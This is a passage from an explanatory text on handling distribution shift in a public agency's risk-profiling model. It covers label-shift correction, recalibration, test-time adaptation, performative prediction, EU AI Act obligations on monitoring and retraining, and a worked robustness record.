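If the share of applications with a mistake rises from 5% to 15%, the correction factor is (0.15/0.85)/(0.05/0.95), or about 3.35. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying these odds by the correction factor gives 1.44, so the corrected score is about 0.59.

This correction never changes the order of the applicants, so if the agency always checks the 650 applications with the highest scores, it will check the same ones as before. The correction matters when the agency uses a fixed cut-off or when caseworkers read the score as a probability. A cut-off of 0.50 on the corrected scores selects the same applicants as a cut-off of 0.23 on the old ones.

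The agency also needs to know the new base rate, and it may not have checked enough new applications to measure it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it from the model's predictions alone. Suppose that, on past cases, the model flagged 70% of faulty applications and 10% of correct ones. Under label shift these two rates stay the same, because the flag depends only on the application. If $q$ is the new share of faulty applications, the share of all applications that the model flags is

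$$f=0.70\,q+0.10\,(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{f-0.10}{0.60}.$$

At a base rate of 5%, the model flags 13% of applications. If it now flags 19%, the new base rate is 0.09/0.60 = 15%. The rate of mistakes has tripled while the share of flagged applications has risen by only about half, so judging by flags alone would understate the increase.

With several possible outcomes, the analyst replaces the two rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each outcome for each true one, and solves a system of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it works with any model, even a biased or badly calibrated one. However, every outcome in the new data must also have occurred in the old data, and the model's predictions must distinguish the outcomes.

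A weak model makes the estimate very uncertain. With 2,000 new applications, the 19% flag rate has a margin of 1.7 percentage points, and dividing by 0.60 gives a margin of 2.9 points for the base rate. If the model had flagged 70% of faulty applications and 60% of correct ones, the margin would be about 21 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that the calculation can also amplify small errors in the confusion matrix. If the model flagged only 8% of new applications, the formula would give a base rate of −3%. Lipton and colleagues recommend replacing negative values with zero when using them as weights in retraining.

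Another method, which Saerens and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses the full scores instead of the flags. The analyst starts from the old base rate, corrects every new score with it, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. As *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains, this method treats the scores as true probabilities, so it is a poor choice for a badly calibrated model.

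Lipton and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs after changing the class frequencies themselves, so label shift was guaranteed. An agency has to check whether it holds, for example by weighting the old cases by their outcomes and seeing whether the result resembles the new applications. Suppose 30% of old faulty applications and 9% of old correct ones came from the self-employed. If the share of faulty applications rose from 5% to 15%, the self-employed share of applicants would rise from 10% to about 12%. If it has reached 40%, something else has changed too, and the corrected scores may be wrong.

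Adjusting a good model in response to noise can also make it worse. Lipton and colleagues propose adjusting the model only when a test indicates that a shift has probably occurred. They also describe a trade-off in how many months of predictions to use. A year of applications gives a precise estimate of the base rate, but if the rate rose steadily from 5% to 15% over that year, the estimate will be about 10%, well below the current 15%.

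### Concept shift: recalibrating or retraining

After the expenses rule changes, reweighting old outcomes cannot show which applications are now faulty. The agency needs outcomes under the new rule, either from new checks or from caseworkers reassessing old applications. The number it needs depends on how much of the model it has to change.

Recalibration keeps the model and changes only what its scores mean. A common version fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the new outcomes:

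$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the old score and $s'$ the new one. Changing $a$ multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the correction for label shift does. Changing $b$ makes the scores more or less extreme.

A single recalibration for all applicants would not suit the new rule. Among applicants with a score of 0.10, 10% of both employees and the self-employed used to have a mistake. Suppose the rate is still 10% for employees but has risen to 30% for the self-employed. If 40% of these applicants are self-employed, recalibrating both groups together gives them all a score of 0.18, which is too high for employees and too low for the self-employed. The agency should recalibrate the self-employed separately. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 checked cases at that score, though the agency can use the formula to pool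 information across scores.

Recalibrating the model separately for self-employed applicants corrects their average score, but it cannot identify those who claimed an expense that the law no longer allows, because their old scores may be the same as those of people who claimed nothing. To tell the two groups apart, the agency has to retrain the model on new outcomes and include the type of expense as an input. Recalibration is a reasonable stopgap until the agency has enough cases to retrain.

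### How far back the training data should go

Including older cases reduces sampling error, but those cases may reflect a relationship that no longer holds. Suppose an agency checks 100 random applications a month and estimates the current share with a mistake by averaging the most recent months. The true share has been rising by half a percentage point a month and is now 10%.

| Months included | Error from old data (points) | Sampling error (points) | Combined error (points) |
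|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The best window in this example is about five months. If the share rose more slowly or the agency checked fewer applications, a longer window would be better. A model has to estimate far more than a single average, so it usually needs more data and a longer window. A window shorter than a year can also leave out seasonal applicants.

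After an abrupt change, such as a new rule for the self-employed, the agency should drop self-employed cases from before the rule or have caseworkers judge them again. It can keep the old cases from employees, because the rule does not affect them. Using a single starting date for all the data would discard the employee cases for no benefit.

Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, makes it easier to plan the checks and any legal approval of the changed model. But a law that takes effect the month after retraining will cause errors for eleven months. Retraining after every alarm is a faster response, but some alarms are false. Each new version also changes the result for some applicants whose circumstances have not changed. An agency can combine the two approaches by retraining once a year, on the date of any relevant change in the law, and whenever checked outcomes confirm an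 alarm.

### Comparing the old and new models on the same cases

A retrained model is not necessarily better than the old one. To find out, both models must be tested on the same recent cases, none of which were used to train either model. It is a natural mistake to compare the new model's error on recent cases with the old model's error before release. At the invented agency, a new model with an error of 12% would look much worse than the old one with 6.5%, although the old one now misjudges 17% of cases.

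Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the agency scores 500 randomly checked applications with both models:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 400 | 15 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 45 |

The old model is wrong on 85 applications (17%) and the new one on 60 (12%). This 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.9 points. Both models were tested on the same 500 applications, so only the 55 that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. With two separate samples of 500, the margin would be about 4.4 points.

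As in monitoring, the checked applications must be a random sample, not just those that the old model flagged. The agency should repeat the comparison for each group and include the old model with recalibrated scores, because this simple correction may do as well as a new model. If the better of the two still misses the limits set before release for some groups, the agency should keep the model suspended for those groups.

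### Adapting a model to live inputs without outcomes

Some researchers want models to correct themselves while in use, with no new outcomes at all. They call this test-time adaptation. The best-known method, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, updates a neural network so that it becomes more confident about the inputs it receives. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

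$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

which is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% against 40% and 0.33 for one of 90% against 10%. For each batch of live inputs, the software:

1. measures the average and spread of the network's internal features on the batch and rescales the features with them, in place of the figures from training;
2. makes its predictions;
3. changes a second set of scaling parameters, less than 1% of the network, so as to reduce the entropy, and uses the changed parameters for the next batch.

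The first step, rescaling, can correct simple changes by itself. For example, if all the images become darker, rescaling removes much of the difference. Adjusting the second set of parameters relies on Wang and colleagues' observation that confident predictions are more often right.

Tent produced large gains on artificially damaged images. On a collection of small photographs with ten classes, it cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%, though rescaling alone brought it down to 17.3%. On damaged versions of ImageNet, the error was 44.0% with Tent and 49.9% with rescaling alone. But Tent makes a network more confident in its predictions, which does not help when most of them are wrong. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on handwritten digits and applied to photographs of house numbers.

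The objective also has a useless solution, because a network that gives every input the same answer with complete confidence has zero entropy. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how often adaptation ends this way by showing networks 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually changed into another. The table shows accuracy on the easiest of these long sequences and the average over five test collections.

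| Method | Easiest long sequence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 20.5% |
| Rescaling alone | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 37.9% |

Over long periods, Tent did far worse than a network that never adapted. Rescaling alone did not cause a collapse, so the damage must have come from the entropy step. EATA, which limits how far the parameters can move, was the only earlier entropy-based method that outperformed the unadapted network on all of these sequences. With a different type of network, however, it also did worse than the unadapted version (38.5% against 42.0%). Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, restores the original network every 1,000 steps, which prevents errors from building up.

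Other methods reset the network when it shows signs of failing instead of at fixed intervals. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) excludes unreliable inputs from the updates and restores the original parameters when entropy becomes suspiciously low. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 38.3% with adaptive resets, compared with 7.7% to 35.9% with fixed intervals, depending on the interval.

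Such settings are generally hard to choose, because people usually do so by comparing results on cases with known outcomes, and test-time adaptation is meant for situations without any. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that studies frequently choose settings on the test data, which no deployer can do. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) found that results on medical images were highly sensitive to settings such as the size and number of updates. Some ways of using a model are unsuitable for test-time adaptation whatever the settings. *REALM* (2023) explains that Tent collapses to a single answer when inputs arrive one at a time, as they often do in applications.

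Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that the live inputs may not even contain enough information to decide whether to adapt. They analyse a simple method that moves the cut-off to the average of the new scores. Suppose correct applications have scores around −2 and faulty ones around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. The best cut-off is 0. The average score then rises to 1, which could have happened in either of two ways:

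| Reason the average rose to 1 | Error with cut-off 0 | Error with cut-off 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A new form adds 1 to every score | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Faulty applications rise from 50% to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the cut-off moves the wrong way because the best cut-off is now slightly below 0. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell the two cases apart, but the full distribution of scores would help. Even after a real change in the form, moving the cut-off is worthwhile only if the change is larger than the sampling error in the average. With 100 applications, the change must be more than about 0.22.

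The best way to adapt a model can also depend on the order of its inputs. Jhawar and Wang compared four adaptation methods and no adaptation on 270 pairs of image streams, where the two streams in each pair contained the same images in a different order. The best of the five options differed between the two streams in 157 pairs, a change that cannot be predicted from a summary of the images that ignores order.

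The case for test-time adaptation in profiling is weak. The survey found little work on tabular data, and Tent only works on neural networks with suitable scaling layers, which rules out the decision-tree models that many agencies use. An adapting model could also give two identical applications different results depending on who else applied that week. If an agency knows that a form has changed, it can correct the affected field directly. If it doesn't know what changed, it needs data on outcomes to correct the model.

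### When decisions shape the data for retraining

A model's decisions partly determine the outcomes it is later retrained on, so those outcomes are not independent evidence about the model, as retraining assumes. One way this happens is through selective labels, where the model's decisions determine which cases are checked. Suppose 10% of applications contain mistakes at both the northern and southern offices of an agency, but the agency's model estimates 12% for the north and 8% for the south because of chance differences in the training data. The agency therefore checks only northern applications. If it records unchecked applications as correct and retrains the model, the estimates become 10% and 0%, and the error for the south grows from 2 to 10 percentage points. If it leaves unchecked applications out, the southern estimate stays at 8% however often the agency retrains. The agency can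 correct that estimate only by checking southern applications at random.

Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges people a higher interest rate because it expects them to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them do default. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, and write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means

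$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Each new model is the best one for the data the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produced returns the same model.

In a hypothetical version of the bank example, 10% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true risk. The bank first predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains the model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20%, where they match the outcomes. The model would then pass a calibration test, even though twice as many borrowers default as would at the lowest rate.

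Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles down like this. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma=\beta$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the distance halves each round.

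If outcomes respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half and always 1 when it predicts less, so the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained. Something similar could happen at the invented agency. If it checks an expense closely, people may stop claiming it wrongly. The retrained model then predicts few mistakes, the agency stops checking, and the wrong claims return.

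Later work relaxes the condition. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can tolerate a stronger response when the model influences only part of the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses a different learning procedure. It needs almost no assumptions about the response if outcomes are yes or no and predictions affect only the outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains a more general form of stability without any assumptions about how people respond.

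A stable model can still have a higher error than other models. The bank's stable model has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank predicted no risk and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10% would default and the error would be only 0.10, even though the prediction is too low. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model, counting each model's effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close to each other if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions, but a bank would have to know how borrowers respond before it could rely on this.

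Evidence from practice is scarce. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated how applicants would respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have demonstrated many proposed solutions only on theoretical models or synthetic data, and calls for more work on governance and human involvement. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, so it does not cover a new law or a recession between rounds of retraining.

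*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the details of a situation often allow a simpler solution. The bank could record the interest rate on each loan and predict the risk of default at a given rate. To separate the effect of the rate from the reasons for charging it, the bank would need some borrowers whose rate did not depend on their score, such as a small random group given the lowest rate. The invented agency can store, with every outcome, which version of the model scored the application and whether a flag or a random draw led to the check. When it retrains, it can weight each case by how likely the agency was to check it, and use the random draws to test whether the new model repeats the old one's errors.

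## Documenting robustness and approving changes

When the invented agency retrains its model, the test results that justified the original release no longer describe the system in use. The AI Act handles such changes as product law does. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". Before release, the provider checks the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. The provider then keeps a file of evidence, monitors the system in use, and must assess it again if it changes too much.

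The table shows which of these duties changed in July 2026. It is based on the official text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who | Duty that bears on robustness | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks and test against limits set in advance | None |
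| 10 | Provider | Use data that represent the people and the setting of use | Rules on sensitive data moved to Article 4a |
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Keep a technical file up to date | More companies may use a simplified form |
| 13 | Provider | State the expected performance and what may reduce it | None |
| 26 | Deployer | Control inputs, monitor, suspend | None |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after release | New date and form for the official template |
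| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | None, but some providers now report to the EU's AI Office |
| 3(23) and 43(4) | Provider | Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification | None |

### What a provider must be able to show

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider must therefore set these before it sees the results, and a dated document is the easiest way to prove that it did. After release, the provider must also evaluate risks that appear in the monitoring data.

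Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. The provider has to state what it assumes the data measure and identify any gaps. The invented agency assumes that a caseworker's finding is correct, and the main gap in its data is that caseworkers checked only applications that looked suspicious.

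In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 180 people who work with data in the EU. They found gaps between current practice and legal expectations, and a need for technical and legal staff to work together more closely. The new expenses rule illustrates this need, because the agency's lawyers know when it takes effect but only the developers know which parts of the model depend on it.

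Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file. For robustness, the most important are:

- the assumptions behind the design, including those about the people the system will assess;
- the origin of the data and how the provider selected them;
- the measures of accuracy and robustness, with reasons for choosing the measures of performance;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
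- the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups;
- changes to the system over its lifecycle, and the plan for monitoring it.

The provider must keep this file available to the authorities for ten years after release.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use given to deployers must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For the invented agency's model, the instructions should give the 6.5% error rate and state that it rises to 11% when 40% of applicants are self-employed, and to 17% if the expenses rule changes as well.

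Article 13 requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", while Annex IV requires them without that qualification. A provider could therefore record the 20% error for self-employed applicants in the file, which the authorities can inspect, and argue that the instructions need not mention it. An agency that buys a system should use the contract to ask for the group results.

### What a deployer must do

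Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Under Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act, they must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data. A benefits agency can't choose who applies, but it controls the application form and which applications go to the model. It can therefore keep the form's fields as the provider specified them and send delivery workers' applications to a caseworker instead.

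A deployer that has reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act borrows its concept of risk from product law, where a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A small rise in error would rarely meet that test. Because people can disagree about what is acceptable, an agency should set the error rate at which it will suspend the model before releasing it.

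Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Article 27 requires them to update this assessment after a change in the groups likely to be affected. A rise in the self-employed share from 10% to 40% could well count as such a change.

Providers and deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is often too short for measuring error. If a lender waits a year to see who defaults but keeps its logs for only six months, it will delete its scores before it can check whether they were right. An organisation should keep each score and the model version that produced it until it has compared the score with the outcome, within the limits of data protection law.

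### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. A provider that sells its system to an agency doesn't see the results of the agency's checks unless the agency shares them, so the contract should specify which results the agency will share and how often.

The 2024 Act required the European Commission to set out a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the amendments, would have dropped the harmonised plan. The final text instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of profiling systems will then have three months before the high-risk requirements apply to them.

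The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III of the Act, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The same reasoning could extend to profiling systems, but the rule that classifies them as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see how the duty could bind their providers before then.

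Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrong flag is not a serious incident by itself, but the agency would probably have to report a finding that its model unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic minority. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but shorter for deaths and some other cases. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The agency should therefore save a copy of the faulty model before retraining it.

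### When retraining needs a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers of most Annex III systems, including benefits models, carry out the assessment themselves. A new assessment therefore requires time and paperwork from the agency, but not an outside inspector's approval.

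The word "affects" is ambiguous. Any retraining changes the accuracy figures in the technical file, so on a broad reading every unplanned retraining is substantial, while on a narrow reading it is substantial only if the new model might no longer meet the requirements. A Commission text on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments, listed guidelines on this question as in preparation. Until the guidelines settle it, a provider can avoid most of the uncertainty by planning its changes before the first assessment.

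For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical file. This exemption does not fit the invented agency's model well, because the model does not learn in use and developers instead replace it once a year. But the agency hardly needs the exemption, since the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes.

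| Change at the invented agency | In the original plan? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on the same fields, within fixed limits | Yes | No |
| Recalibrated scores for the self-employed, by a method in the plan | Yes | No |
| Type of expense added as a new field | No | Probably |
| Decision-tree model replaced by a language model | No | Almost certainly |
| Flags stop payments automatically | No | Yes, because the purpose changes |

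Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, along with test reports on them. A plan containing only the sentence "the model may be retrained when necessary" would not be enough. The agency can test its plan on old data by training a model on the first year's cases, retraining it on the second year's by the planned method, and checking whether the retrained model would have met the limits in the third year.

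The limits should be measured against the version that the provider originally assessed. If the plan instead allowed each new version's error to be up to 1 percentage point higher than the last version's, the error could rise from 6.5% to 11.5% over five retrainings without any version breaking the plan.

A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on all the provider's duties. A city could become a provider this way if it buys a model and retrains it on local cases in a way the seller hadn't planned for. Since the Omnibus, the seller's duty to cooperate expressly includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing.

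Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance, but this grace period ends early if a system's design changes significantly, which a recital equates with a substantial modification. This creates a poor incentive, because an agency that redesigns an outdated model in 2028 could have to comply about two years earlier than one that leaves it alone.

### Self-learning criteria in passenger profiling

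Planning a change in advance does not always make it lawful. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which compare them with "pre-determined criteria" to find travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice held that these words rule out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

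The Court reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had selected someone. Officers then could not properly carry out the review that the directive requires, and the traveller could not effectively challenge the match in court. Review matters because, according to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

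The ruling interprets one directive and does not forbid machine learning in general. It leaves open whether police may use a model trained on past cases if its parameters stay fixed after training. Human review of every new version would address the objection about unsupervised change, but not the one about opacity, because even a fixed neural network may be impossible to explain.

For passenger screening, the judgment is stricter than Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which lets a system change itself within planned limits without a new assessment. The directive doesn't cover the invented agency, but having a person approve each new version would still be sensible. This takes little work when the agency retrains once a year, and it protects the agency if a court applies similar reasoning to benefits.

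### Where the technical standards stand

Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into procedures. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may also prove compliance in other ways.

The main standard for Article 15 will be prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Act's standards were originally due on 30 April 2025, but Tamponi and colleagues later reported that the two bodies expected to finish in early 2026. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that prEN 18229-2 was still in preparation.

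Providers can already consult ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report that the European bodies have adopted. It gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks and divides them into three kinds:

- statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops from its level on a reference data set;
- formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model has some property but need restrictive assumptions;
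- empirical methods, which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

If the invented agency used a neural network, reweighting its test cases would be a statistical method, and having caseworkers judge old applications under the new rule would be an empirical one. A formal method might prove that a one-euro change in income never changes a flag. The report sets no limits for any of these methods and does not cover decision-tree models. The second part of the series describes formal methods in more detail. A planned third part should cover deliberate attacks and distribution shift, but again only for neural networks.

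Experts disagree about how general the standards should be. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements for all AI systems, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think this combination is hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards bodies, allows specifications for particular fields and asks for at least a range of technical options.

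They propose general standards for terms and principles, more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of recommended methods to which providers could contribute. The collection could be easier to keep current than a standard. But if providers could choose freely from it, some would pick the methods that made their models look best.

One of their own examples suggests that even a standard for each sector might be too general. They compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the one for kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack, and the one for tuberculosis by moving it from Chinese to American patients. The networks are in the same sector and of the same broad type, yet they needed different tests.

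More detailed standards would not settle how much error is acceptable either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect even standards for specific tasks to leave this to providers, because standards bodies usually avoid such value judgments and scientists don't agree on thresholds. A standard for benefits systems could still require results for each group and random checks of unflagged applications. But a ministry or parliament is better placed than a technical committee to decide how many innocent people an agency may investigate, because that is a political question.

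### A robustness record for the invented agency

The agency has no standard to follow, so it can summarise its evidence on one page. The record below describes the model after the agency has enlarged its test set to 1,800 employees and 1,540 self-employed applicants, but before the new expenses rule takes effect. It does not replace the technical file. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
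|---|---|
| System and purpose | Version 1; selects applications for a full check by a caseworker and never stops a payment |
| Intended population | Employees and self-employed people; caseworkers handle anyone with a type of income absent from the training data |
| Changes covered | A self-employed share between 10% and 35% |
| Changes not covered | The new expenses rule, which raised the error for the self-employed to 35% in a test |
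| Error by group | Employees 5% (4% to 6%); self-employed 20% (18% to 22%) |
| Overall error | 6.5% (5.6% to 7.4%) at a 10% share; 10.3% (9.3% to 11.2%) at a 35% share |
| Tolerance | Upper end of the interval at most 11.5% overall and 25% for the self-employed |
| Alarm on inputs | Stability index for employment status above 0.25, calculated monthly |
| Alarm on error | Sequential test on 10 randomly chosen self-employed applicants a month reaches 20; restarts each January |
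| Planned changes | Yearly retraining on the same fields; release only if the new version meets the tolerance above |
| Person responsible | Head of applications, who may suspend the model alone; a named deputy |
| Conditions for suspension | Caseworkers take over all self-employed applications if the share passes 35% or the error alarm sounds |

The range of covered changes ends at 35% because of the tolerance. At a share of 40%, the error would be 11%, but the interval would reach 12%, which is above the limit.

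### How an assessor finds a gap

An assessor, such as an internal auditor or a market surveillance authority, would first compare the results with the tolerance. The upper ends of the intervals are 11.2% overall and 22% for the self-employed, so both are within tolerance. The assessor would then check whether the input alarm goes off before the model leaves its tested range. The stability index exceeds 0.25 when about 29% of applicants are self-employed, which gives the agency a margin of 6 percentage points.

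The assessor finds the gap by working out what the agency would do about each change named in the record. Suppose the new expenses rule takes effect on 1 January. The forms look the same, so the stability index stays at zero. Only the error alarm can detect the change, and at an error rate of 35% it takes a little over 50 checks on average to go off, or more than five months at 10 checks a month. If each check takes two months to complete, the agency suspends the model after about seven months. With 1,000 self-employed applicants a year, the model makes nearly 90 more mistakes in that time than it would have under the old rule.

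The agency knew before release that the model would fail under this rule, and the record lists the failed test. But none of the conditions for suspending the model mentions the rule. The agency should add a condition that caseworkers handle self-employed applications from the day any change to the rules on income or expenses takes effect until a new version passes the tests. It should also require the legal department to tell the head of applications about such changes several months ahead.

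The assessor should also ask whether the agency can carry out the suspension. If the self-employed share passes 35%, caseworkers will have to review more than 3,500 of 10,000 applications, but they have time for only 1,000. The record needs to state what happens to the rest.
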